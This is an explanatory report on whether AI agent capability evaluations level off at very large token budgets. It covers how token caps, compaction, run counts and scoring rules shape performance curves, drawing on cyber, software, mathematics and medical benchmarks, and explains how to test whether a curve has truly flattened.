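# Do AI capability evaluations level off at very large token budgets?

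## What a token budget is, and what a flat score can mean

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Developers use these evaluations to compare models, and both developers and governments use them to judge how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. Increasingly, the system being tested is an agent, which is a language model that works through a task in many steps by running commands on a computer, reading the output and choosing what to do next. An agent can keep going for a very long time, so the tester has to decide when to stop it.

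Testers often set that limit in tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. The token budget is the most tokens an agent may use in one attempt at a task. Scores depend on this budget, since an agent that fails within one million tokens may succeed within ten million. Anyone using a score to measure what a model can do needs to know whether such gains continue at fifty or a hundred million tokens or stop well before.

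Studies differ in which tokens they count. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) was written mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It counts everything the model reads (input tokens), everything it writes (output tokens) and the working it produces before it answers (reasoning tokens), but not the tokens used by any second model that grades the answers. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports only output tokens, including reasoning tokens. For a long run, the two counts can differ by a factor of more than 100. In this report, "token budget" means the fuller count unless stated otherwise.

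### Agents, scaffolds and cyber tests

A language model by itself only turns one piece of text into another. The scaffold is the program around it that gives it tools, keeps the history of its work and decides when to stop. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic scaffold in which the model writes a single command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit. A run is one attempt at one task, from start to stop. The same model and scaffold can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so testers make several runs. METR, the research organisation behind that paper, now starts six runs per task under a token limit and a time limit, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough budget (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier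 AI Models*).

Every model also has a context window, the most text it can take in at once. The smallest window among the models McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens. Longer runs need compaction. Once the history passes a set length (130,000 tokens in their setup), the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier history, and the run continues. The agent loses whatever the summary omits unless it finds that information again.

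Much of the evidence on very large budgets comes from cybersecurity, where two kinds of test are common. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained exercise in which the agent must find a hidden string (the flag), for example by breaking into a website or cracking a cipher. AISI's suite has 71 of these tasks, and a run either finds the flag or fails. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the agent must complete a long chain of steps. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company that ends with the theft of data from a protected database. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues analysed CTF runs with budgets of 50 million tokens and range runs with budgets of up to 100 million.

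### Why the totals reach tens of millions

Most of the total is text the model rereads, because the scaffold resends the history of the run at every step. Agents write only a small part of it.

In a made-up example, an agent's history grows by 1,000 tokens a step, of which the model writes 400 and its tools return 600. The agent reads about 1,000 tokens at step 1, about 2,000 at step 2 and about 100,000 at step 100. The first hundred steps therefore use 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million tokens, although the model has written only 40,000. In general, if each step adds *a* tokens, *n* steps use about *a* × *n*²/2, so doubling the steps quadruples the tokens. Compaction stops this quadratic growth. If the scaffold replaces the history with a 10,000-token summary whenever it reaches 130,000 tokens, the agent from then on reads about 70,000 tokens a step on average, and a budget of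 50 million lasts for a little over 700 steps, during which the model writes fewer than 300,000 tokens.

Real agents show the same pattern. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. Their agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-turn reasoning problem, and input tokens accounted for most of the gap. But rereading is cheap when the provider caches the unchanged part of the history. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents repairing bugs spread over several places in a program, cached rereading made up 96% of input tokens. Very large budgets also cost less than their size suggests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average run under a limit of 50 million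 tokens cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

A performance curve plots average success against tokens used. Each run counts as a failure until it succeeds and as a success from then on, so the curve can rise or stay level but never fall. A run is censored if the budget stops it before it succeeds. Nobody knows how many tokens such a run would have needed. It might have succeeded with slightly more than the budget, or it might never have succeeded.

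The token axis is normally logarithmic, which means that equal distances stand for equal multiples. One reason is that the tokens at which runs succeed can differ by a factor of a thousand or more. The other is the way scores tend to rise. On its cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or some 5.4 points per doubling. This is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis the line appears to level off, because going from 50 to 52 million tokens adds only about 0.3 of a point, and a reader could easily mistake a steady rise for a plateau. But the logarithmic axis makes it harder to see how many more tokens each doubling uses. The step from 25 to 50 million is as wide as the step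 from 1 to 2 million and uses 25 times as many tokens.

A tester with 50 million tokens can use them all in one long run (serial compute) or divide them among ten independent runs of 5 million each (parallel compute). A long run gives the model room to explore and repair mistakes, while several short runs let it start afresh. A model that gains nothing from a longer run may still gain from more runs.

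### The assumption that models level off early

Evaluators limit steps, tokens, time or money to keep tests affordable and comparable. These limits are harmless if a larger budget would barely change the result, which AISI says was broadly true until recently. Many models' scores levelled off quickly because the models lost track of the state of the task, failed to recover from errors and planned poorly over long stretches, so a larger budget mostly raised the cost.

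In METR's 2025 work, Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model can complete at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. Because a time horizon is calculated from success rates, too small a token budget would have distorted it. They gave the models token limits that they considered high enough for success to plateau, and they plotted success against cost. Every model in the plot did better with more tokens, but most models' success rates leveled off far below their token limits. The plot omits o3 and o4-mini, which were the newest models in the study and so the most likely to break the pattern.

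Transcripts from the same study suggest why extra tokens did so little. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, according to what went wrong. In 12 of the GPT-4 failures, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. One related model put a stray backslash into a Python file, tried repeatedly to fix the error, and gave up. A budget ten times larger doesn't help an agent stuck in such a loop. Only 2 of the o1 failures were of this kind.

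In 16 of the o1 failures, half the total, the agent abandoned the task too early, compared with 8 of the GPT-4 failures. The comparison is rough because o1 was failing at harder tasks. Raising the limit does not help here either, this time because the agent stopped on its own, but a scaffold that sent it back to work might have improved its results. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds made limited use of compute and that better use might lead to substantially different scores, so they showed a plateau only for those models in those scaffolds.

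In a newer study, Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on each problem and ranked the four runs by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then stopped rising, and the expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file. This does not establish the old assumption, because the ranking sorts runs by the tokens they happened to use, and runs that go wrong tend to be long. It does not show what a larger or smaller allowance would have done to the same run. A study of cyber tasks by AISI and the security company Irregular did raise the allowance, and found that the assumption did not hold for recent models.

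### What can make a curve go flat

A plot of scores against token budget cannot by itself show why the scores level off. McFadyen and colleagues note that weak gains may mean that extra compute does not help, or that the test protocol has created the limit. Broken tasks and small samples can also produce a plateau.

A score may be flat because the model is unable to use more tokens. For example, an agent attacking a web server might settle on the wrong kind of flaw after 300,000 tokens and still be trying variations on the same idea at 30 million. People usually mean this when they call a plateau a limit of the model. In the extreme case, called a floor effect, the tasks are so hard for the model that its score stays near zero at every budget tested. A floor effect shows that these tasks are out of the model's reach under that protocol, but not how well the model would use a large budget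 on somewhat easier tasks.

A score can also go flat because the agent has solved every task that can be solved. If an agent solves 47 of 50 tasks within a million tokens, and the other three are impossible because their builder forgot to put the flag on the server, its score stays at 94% at any larger budget. On harder tasks, the score might have kept rising as the budget grew.

The setup can also stop the run or misdirect it. A tester might allow 50 million tokens but leave in place an old limit of 100 steps, which the invented agent, with its 1,000-token steps, reaches at 5 million. Its curve is then flat from 5 to 50 million tokens, however capable the model is. Step limits and timeouts are easy to look up. McFadyen and colleagues also list poor management of the history and too few chances to revise an answer, which are harder to notice because the run may keep using tokens. For example,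 if a compaction summary drops a password, the agent may use its next few million tokens recovering it.

Too few runs can hide a real gain. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task by 5 million tokens and a 30% chance by 50 million. Each run then has a 20% chance of succeeding between those two points. With five runs, there is about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) that none does, and the tester would see no gain even though the true success rate triples. Averaging over dozens of tasks reduces this noise, but less so if only a few hard tasks can produce late successes. AISI cautions that its own curves and plateaus could shift with larger samples.

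Several of these causes can also affect the same average score. One task may be broken, another too hard for the model, and a third cut short by a timeout.

### Plateaus and saturated benchmarks

A plateau is a stretch of the performance curve where more tokens bring little or no gain. A saturated benchmark is one on which models come so close to the highest attainable score that it no longer distinguishes between them. The two are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use "saturate" for both. When Bai and colleagues write that accuracy "saturates" at higher costs, for example, they are describing a plateau.

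Scores can plateau well below a test's maximum. HealthBench consists of medical conversations, which a second model grades against physicians' checklists. When McFadyen and colleagues tested models on its hard questions, every model's score levelled off within 16,000 tokens, yet no run earned full marks. Saturation, by contrast, appears when testers try to tell strong models apart. In a note on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) reports wider error bars for current models as its benchmark "begins to saturate". METR now marks estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

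A larger budget can itself saturate a test. A METR review of capability metrics quotes an AISI post reporting that, without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates on AISI's tasks were too high to calculate a time horizon. A small budget is therefore reasonable for ranking models, but it is a poor way to find out what the strongest of them can do.

### Why a rising curve matters for safety

If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do with more tokens. The same METR review distinguishes a score at fixed spending from a score at a "practical plateau", the point beyond which further spending brings too little improvement to be worthwhile. It notes that the second score is not well defined if the curve never flattens. A fixed budget cuts off longer tasks first, because they tend to need more tokens. No model that AISI tested completed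 The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded them all as unable to complete it.

Such a record can feed directly into safety decisions because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, many leading developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to measured capabilities. A rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, in AISI's illustration, could move a model past a threshold in a risk assessment, and an assessor who saw only the first figure would not know it. Conversely, someone who blames every plateau on the setup will keep paying for tokens that don't raise the score. Published results often don't let readers check for either mistake. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources of benchmark scores, including research papers, developers' reports on their own models and public leaderboards, and found that 42 stated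 no token budget.

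## Running an evaluation across a wide range of budgets

To measure a performance curve, a tester gives each run a very large budget and records how many tokens the agent has used when it first succeeds. Before the first run, the tester chooses the tasks, the unit of budget, the cap, the number of runs per task, the scaffold, the compaction rule and the scoring rule. The study by McFadyen and colleagues is a useful model because it applied nearly the same procedure to seven very different tests.

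In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues ran three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 (the original, 5.2 and 5.4) on five tests. Each model attempted each of the 398 tasks ten times, for a total of 23,880 runs. In five of the ten attempts, the scaffold reported after each answer whether it was correct. The study also includes AISI's existing data from two cyber tests, the CTF suite (ten models) and The Last Ones (five models), with five runs per model on each task. It covers twelve models in all.

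| Test | What the agent does | How testers score it | Tasks | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Carries out jobs at a computer's command line | Automatic tests | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes the code of real software projects | Automatic tests | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solves expert-level mathematics problems | Automatic check of the answer | 12 | 10 million |
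| HealthBench (hard questions) | Replies to medical conversations | Second model with physicians' checklists | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert questions from many disciplines | Second model with a reference answer | 100 | 5 million |
| AISI's CTF suite | Finds a hidden flag | Flag found or not | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Attacks a simulated company network | Steps completed, out of 32 | 1 | 100 million |

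### Tasks

The tasks have to be hard enough that some of them need a large budget, and the tester needs a reliable way to check the answers. McFadyen and colleagues dropped three of the 89 TerminalBench tasks because the scoring program did not reliably return a score. They also removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, since an agent that may answer repeatedly can reach the right option by guessing. They gave every model the same fixed set of 100 tasks from the larger tests. Using a subset kept the cost down, but it made their scores not directly comparable with published ones.

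When an evaluation has few tasks, each one strongly affects the curve. FrontierMath contributed only twelve problems, so if a model begins to solve one of them reliably at 5 million tokens, its curve rises by more than eight percentage points. The problems are also public, and newer models may have seen them in training.

As models improve, testers need harder tasks, but they may not know whether those tasks can be solved. After a model completed The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI built a series of more difficult ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Until an agent or person breaks into such a network, a score of zero could mean either that the model is too weak or that the task is impossible. Two models succeeded in every completed run on this range, so it can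 be solved.

### Unit of budget

A tester can limit tokens, turns (steps the agent takes), money or time. Each limit has drawbacks, and *Can a $10 Million Inference Budget Uncover AI's Real Upper Limit?*, besthub.dev's summary of an argument by the AI researcher Noam Brown, describes several of them. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a million tokens can be more text for one model than for another. Cost depends on how efficiently the provider uses its hardware, and running time is a poor measure of total work if the system generates many pieces of text in parallel.

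Turns are easy to count, and Irregular limited each run to 1,000 of them in its joint study with AISI. But a late turn normally uses far more tokens than an early one because the agent rereads a longer history. McFadyen and colleagues had to convert turns to tokens when they compared their token caps with the limits in published evaluations. For SWE-Bench Pro, whose usual limits are 50 to 250 turns, they looked up how many tokens their own runs had used by the 50th and 250th turn, averaged the totals for each model and took the median across models. The result was 473,000 tokens for 50 turns and about 16 million for 250, so five times as many turns used roughly 34 times as many tokens. They used the same method to convert TerminalBench's time limits, which range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, into about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens.

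Some researchers count tool calls, such as web searches. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses tool calls rather than tokens to set budgets for web search agents, because the number of searches limits how much an agent can find out and because a sensible token budget is hard to set in advance. It then compares agents by their total cost, which is the price of the tokens plus the price of each search and page visit. Cost is a good measure when tools are expensive, but prices change, so identical runs a few months apart can have different costs.

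For capability tests, a token cap is usually the most practical choice. The tester should still record turns, time, cost and the split between input, cached input and output tokens for every run, because nobody can work these figures out later from the token total.

### A provisional cap

The token cap determines how much of the curve a tester sees. McFadyen and colleagues describe their caps as ten to a thousand times typical defaults. This is true for some tests, but not in comparison with the larger budgets already used for software. Their cap of 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro was less than twice the 16 million that corresponds to 250 turns, and their cap of 10 million on TerminalBench was only about 1.4 times the highest usual budget. Their data therefore extend much less far beyond existing budgets in software than on, for example, Humanity's Last Exam, where they went from 64,000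 tokens to 5 million.

Task length is a rough guide to what budget to start with. AISI compared the time skilled humans need for 289 software and cyber tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long one took millions, and week-long work runs into billions. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, but a cap of 1 million tokens would clearly be too low for a test whose tasks take people several hours.

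A low cap can also be deliberate, like the 2.5 million tokens to which AISI limits runs when it estimates time horizons.

### Runs per task

Five runs per task is common at large budgets. On the CTF suite, AISI used ten runs per task for models up to Claude 4 Opus and five from GPT-5 onwards, with a 2.5-million-token limit in both cases. With five runs, a single task's measured success rate can only be a multiple of 20%. The average over the suite is much steadier. With 71 tasks and five runs each, its standard error from run-to-run variation is at most about 2.7 percentage points. A cyber range is a single task, so it needs more runs for an equally steady score.

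Tasks don't all need the same number of runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a program, optstop, that checks results as they come in and stops repeating a task once the estimate of its success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It applies the same rules to whole groups of tasks. In tests on public benchmarks, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the score estimates.

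Evaluators with large token budgets will probably save less than was saved on those benchmarks, which included MATH and GPQA Diamond. These consist of questions rather than long agent tasks, and AISI says that a design with fewer runs leaves less to save. Stopping early is also riskiest when successes are rare, because the purpose of the test may be to find a single success. The program requests more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, but with only five planned runs, there is little more to collect. AISI recommends first trying early stopping on a finished evaluation, to check that the shortened version would have given the same result.

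### Scaffold and compaction

McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold for the five tests in their main experiment, built with Inspect, AISI's open-source software for evaluations. For software and mathematics, the agent had a command line and Python. For the medical and general-knowledge questions, its only tool was for submitting an answer. All models ran at a high reasoning setting with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, a limit separate from the budget for the run. A scaffold built for a specific test might have produced better scores, but the aim was to find out what simple, general methods achieve.

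The compaction rule changes how much work an agent can do with the same number of tokens. The invented agent in the previous section, whose history grows by 1,000 tokens a step, completes a little over 700 steps within 50 million tokens if the scaffold compacts the history at 130,000. A model with a context window of a million tokens would allow compaction at 500,000 instead. The agent would then reread a much longer history as it worked and use up its 50 million tokens after about 316 steps, before the first compaction. It would keep every detail of its work but get less than half as many steps. Either rule may be better for a given task. A comparison between models is hard to interpret if the rule differs between them, so McFadyen and colleagues set one threshold low enough for the smallest context window in their study.

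### The performance curve

For run *i*, let *sᵢ* be its final score, which on a pass-or-fail task is 1 or 0, and let *κᵢ* be the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. McFadyen and colleagues define the curve of a single run as

*Sᵢ*(*t*) = 0 if *t* < *κᵢ*, and *Sᵢ*(*t*) = *sᵢ* if *t* ≥ *κᵢ*

A run that never succeeds stays at zero. The performance curve is the mean over all *N* runs:

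*S*(*t*) = (*S*₁(*t*) + *S*₂(*t*) + … + *S*ₙ(*t*)) / *N*

Suppose an agent attempts one task four times, with a cap of 50 million tokens per run. Run A succeeds after 6 million tokens, run B after 8 million and run C after 30 million, while run D reaches the cap without succeeding. The curve of success rate against token budget is at 0% below 6 million tokens, then rises to 25% at 6 million, 50% at 8 million and 75% at 30 million, where it stays up to the cap. Run D is censored, meaning it stopped at the cap and its result with a larger budget is unknown, so the curve might reach 100% at 60 million tokens or stay at 75% however large the budget.

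The same calculation works for many tasks if each task has the same number of runs. If the tester stopped repeating some tasks early, a plain mean over all runs gives too much weight to the tasks with more runs. The simplest fix is to average within each task first and then across tasks.

On tests with partial credit, this definition counts a run as zero until it reaches its best score. Suppose a medical answer earns 40% of the points after 5,000 tokens and a revised answer earns 45% after 2 million. The run's curve stays at zero until 2 million tokens and then jumps to 45%, although a tester who stopped it at 10,000 tokens would have recorded 40%. The definition therefore understates scores at small budgets and exaggerates late gains. This can't explain why HealthBench scores levelled off so early, because it would make them appear to level off later. Plotting the best score reached so far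 would give an accurate score for every budget, and the curve would be the same on pass-or-fail tasks.

### Reading small budgets from a long run

If the agent does not know its token limit, one run with a cap of 50 million tokens also shows what would have happened with any smaller cap. The agent has no reason to behave differently in its first 10 million tokens under a 50 million cap than under a 10 million cap. In the four-run example, a tester with a cap of 10 million would have seen runs A and B succeed and reported 50%, which is the height of the curve at 10 million tokens.

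Measuring scores at several budgets within a single long run saves a good deal of money. Separate runs at 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 million tokens could use up to 88 million in total, while one long run uses at most 50 million. It also makes the comparison between budgets cleaner, because a higher score at 50 million than at 10 million can't be due to a luckier set of runs. The drawback is that if an agent happens to solve a task early in a run, that success raises every later point on the curve too.

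The method fails if the agent knows its budget and plans accordingly. Liu and colleagues studied this by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro questions from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web searching. They limited how often the agent could use each of its two tools, searching and opening a page. When the agent wasn't told its remaining budget, raising the limit from 10 to 30 calls per tool increased the average number of searches from about 8 to 14, but raising it to 100 had almost no further effect. Accuracy was 10.3%, 10.5% and 12.6% at limits of 10, 30 and 100.

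Liu and colleagues then added a short message after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining, along with initial advice on how to search with a large or small budget. Accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.8% with a limit of 10 calls, and from 12.6% to 14.6% with a limit of 100. The differences are small, and each of the 100-call figures has an uncertainty of about 1.2 points, but agents did better with the message on all three sets of questions and with all three models tested. An agent that knows it has 100 calls may begin with a broad search, while one that knows it has only 10 may go straight for the most likely answer, so cutting off a 100-call run after 10 calls would not show how well an agent does when it knows its limit is 10.

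If the agent can see its budget, the tester has to make separate runs for each budget. An agent that has a good guess after 5 million tokens may not submit it if it has 45 million left, but with a limit of 5 million it would have submitted the guess and perhaps passed. The tester also needs separate runs if the scaffold asks for a final answer when the budget is nearly gone, or if they change any other setting along with the cap, such as the compaction threshold or the reasoning limit per call.

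### Which answer to score

An agent with a large budget may submit several answers. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 in a run, although the scaffold ended the run if the agent kept submitting the same one. They counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, so the performance curve can never fall as the budget grows. For example, an agent that submits a correct answer after 1 million tokens and replaces it with a wrong one after 4 million still counts as successful at every budget from 1 million up.

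Counting a run as a success if any of its answers is correct is reasonable for a CTF task, because an attacker who finds the flag has succeeded whatever the agent does next. It's less realistic for medical advice, where a patient who gets three different answers may have no way to tell which is right. McFadyen and colleagues therefore also scored the runs that had no correctness feedback by their first answer alone and by their last answer alone. Success rates fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because the models settled on correct answers and kept them. The main results on long runs and on parallel runs stayed the same under all three rules.

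The last answer can score lower than the best one partly because the agent produced a correct answer and failed to keep it. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues had a language model choose among the answers, which closed much of the gap on some tests. A tester who reports the best-answer curve should say who would recognise the best answer in practice. If nobody would, the last-answer score is closer to what a user would get, and that score can fall as the budget grows.

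Crediting any correct answer also makes grading errors more serious, because one mistaken pass counts for the rest of the run. GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, graded two of the tests. To check its grading, McFadyen and colleagues had two stronger models regrade a sample of answers from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4o-mini had passed only one of the 2,186 answers that both models marked wrong. It had failed 22 of the 184 that they marked right, so its errors mostly lowered the scores.

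Even a very low rate of mistaken passes adds up over many attempts. If a grader passes one in 2,000 wrong answers, the chance that it passes at least one is about 5% over 100 independent wrong answers and almost 40% over 999. The actual risk in this study was much smaller because agents rarely submitted that many answers and the errors were concentrated in a few questions. But someone who plans to allow hundreds of answers per run should first test the grader on wrong answers, or use tasks with an automatic check.

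### Choosing the final cap

A few pilot runs on the harder tasks show whether the provisional cap is sensible. A useful measure is the cost per success, which Irregular proposed and AISI adopted in their joint study. It is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. It is high at very small budgets, because the tester pays for many runs and few or none succeed, and it falls as successes come in. Eventually it rises again, because in most of the remaining runs the agent has made a fatal mistake or faces a problem it cannot solve, and extra tokens only prolong the run. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

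The table applies the idea to the four runs above. It assumes a price of $1 per million tokens, and each run stops when it succeeds.

| Budget per run (tokens) | Success rate | Tokens used by all four runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0% | 20 million | No successes |
| 6 million | 25% | 24 million | $24.00 |
| 8 million | 50% | 30 million | $15.00 |
| 20 million | 50% | 54 million | $27.00 |
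| 30 million | 75% | 74 million | $24.67 |
| 50 million | 75% | 94 million | $31.33 |

The number of tokens used per success is lowest at a budget of 8 million tokens. At that point, run A has used 6 million tokens and the other three have used 8 million each, a total of 30 million for two successes. The figure then rises, dips slightly when run C succeeds at 30 million, and rises again.

AISI presents the lowest point as a way to estimate capability well without overspending. It is relevant to an attacker who wants the cheapest route to a break-in and can start again as often as necessary, but it can be much too low as a cap for measuring capability. In the example, a tester who stopped at 8 million tokens would report a success rate of 50% and miss the rise to 75% at 30 million.

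More recently, AISI has instead been trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach, meaning the hardest tasks it can solve, has stopped rising with more compute. Such a cap would depend on what the model can do, regardless of price. AISI has not yet published a rule for setting one, and testers still need a separate test for whether the curve has really levelled off. Until then, it makes sense to run the pilot with the strongest available model, since newer models tend to benefit more from large budgets, and to set the cap well above the latest success. All the models in a comparison should then have the same cap.

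### What large budgets cost

AISI reported an average cost of about $10 for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that rate, five runs on each of 71 CTF tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, and comparing ten models would cost about $35,500. Even if every run cost $60, more than AISI's most expensive run, one model would cost $21,300. The $10 average comes from a subset of AISI's tasks and from models released up to November 2025, so a harder set of tasks or a more expensive model could cost considerably more.

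For comparison, *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, from the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts the cost of running that model through nine benchmarks at $3,013. A single cyber suite at a very large budget can therefore cost about as much as a whole set of ordinary tests.

Costs vary widely between tasks. In Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns, the average cost was under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and a few of the hardest approached $100. Much of the money is spent on failed runs, because a run can stop once it succeeds. In the four-run example, the one unsuccessful run used 50 million of the 94 million tokens.

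Caching makes long runs much cheaper. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Rereading cached text costs 90% less than ordinary input, and storing new text in the cache costs 25% more. At these prices, a full run of 50 million tokens by the invented agent with the 130,000-token compaction rule would cost about $73 with caching and $510 without it. The $73 includes about $49 for rereading, $10 for storing new text and $14 for output. With GPT-5.6 Sol, whose prices are 40% of Astra's, the cached run would cost about $29.

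Longer runs on cyber ranges cost more, but still less than many experts charge for a day's work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. AISI made ten runs per model on The Last Ones, so the total for each Claude model was about $850. The estimates for two Chinese models with downloadable weights were $46 a run for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran these models through other providers, so its actual costs may have been different.

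A model with a lower price per token may save little if it needs many more tokens to solve the same task, so AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair had solved in every attempt. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so the cheaper model kept most of its advantage. The comparison excludes every task that either model sometimes failed, which are the tasks where a large budget matters most.

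Newer models can also finish difficult work quickly. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Even when such runs are affordable, their length can be a practical obstacle. Twelve runs of at least that length take more than 63 hours one after another, so a tester who wants results within a day needs to run several copies of the network at once.

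## Deciding whether a performance curve has levelled off

Once the runs have ended, the tester must judge whether the performance curve was still rising at the token cap. Judging by eye is unreliable, because the same curve looks flatter on a wider plot. McFadyen and colleagues instead calculate how steeply the curve rises over the last doubling of the budget.

### The slope over the last doubling

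Let *y*(cap) be the average score at the cap and *y*(cap/2) the average score at half the cap, both in percentage points. The slope is

*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain over a doubling by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, gives the slope, which is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that rises from 47% at 25 million tokens to 50% at 50 million has a slope of about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues use "weak remaining growth" for a slope below 1 point, which means the score rose by less than 0.3 of a point over the last doubling. At a steady 1 point per tenfold increase, a model would gain only two points between 50 million and 5 billion tokens. By comparison, AISI's illustrative model, which gains about 5.4 points per doubling, has a slope of about 18.

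On a pass-or-fail test, the slope depends on how many runs first succeed between half the cap and the cap. The table shows how much a few new successes raise the slope with five runs per task.

| Test | Runs | Slope with one new success | Slope with two | Highest plausible slope with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's CTF suite | 355 | 0.94 | 1.87 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 430 | 0.77 | 1.55 | 2.3 |
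| SWE-Bench Pro | 500 | 0.66 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| FrontierMath | 60 | 5.5 | 11.1 | 17 |

On the three larger tests, one new success counts as weak growth but two do not, so a single run can change the verdict. On SWE-Bench Pro, for instance, Opus 4.5 was above the threshold only without correctness feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it. One or two lucky runs could produce this pattern. On FrontierMath, any new success puts a model far above the threshold. McFadyen and colleagues call the threshold a descriptive convention, and it is not a significance test.

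The last column shows how much growth could remain even if no run succeeded in the last doubling of the token budget. If each run had a probability *p* of succeeding in that doubling, the chance of no success in *n* independent runs would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is an approximate 95% upper bound on *p*. With 355 runs, the bound is 0.84%, or 2.8 points per tenfold increase in the budget. To rule out a slope of 1 point per tenfold increase, a tester would need about 1,000 runs with no new success, or 14 on each of 71 tasks.

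The CTF suite is therefore large enough to distinguish a plateau from a steep rise, since a slope of 18 would produce about 19 new successes in 355 runs. Sixty runs are barely enough to make even this distinction, because a model with that slope would show no new successes about 4% of the time.

Measuring over a wider range helps a little. If no run succeeds over the last two doublings, from 12.5 to 50 million tokens, the upper bound for 355 runs falls from 2.8 to 1.4. But a curve that is flat over one range can still rise over the next. In the four-run example from the previous section, a tester with a cap of 20 million tokens would have measured a slope of zero and missed the success at 30 million.

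On tests with partial credit, the slope can depend heavily on how the curve is defined. With five runs on The Last Ones, one more step in one run raises the average by 0.6 of a point, a slope of about 2. But under McFadyen and colleagues' definition, a run that completes its twentieth and last step just before the cap adds all 20 steps to the curve at once, and the slope jumps to more than 40. Plotting the best score so far avoids this jump.

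Percentage points can also understate progress near the top of the scale. A rise from 98% to 99% is only one point, but it halves the failure rate. In its review of capability metrics, METR (2026) suggests measuring reliability as −log₁₀(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. This measure rises by one each time the failure rate falls tenfold.

### Several runs of the same task

The upper bounds above treat all runs as independent. That is acceptable if the tester only wants to know about these 71 tasks, because separate runs of a task don't influence each other. Usually, though, the tasks represent a wider class of problems, and then five runs of one task provide less information than one run of each of five tasks. Runs of the same task share its difficulty and bugs, so if one run needs 40 million tokens to succeed, the others may well need about as many. In the extreme case, all five runs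 of a task always have the same result, so the 355 runs contain no more information than 71, and the upper bound rises from 2.8 to about 14 points per tenfold increase. For the twelve FrontierMath problems, it rises to about 73.

The usual remedy is to resample whole tasks. The tester draws 71 tasks at random from the original 71, allowing repeats, includes all five runs of each drawn task, and recalculates the slope. The tester repeats this several thousand times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the slopes as an interval for the slope.

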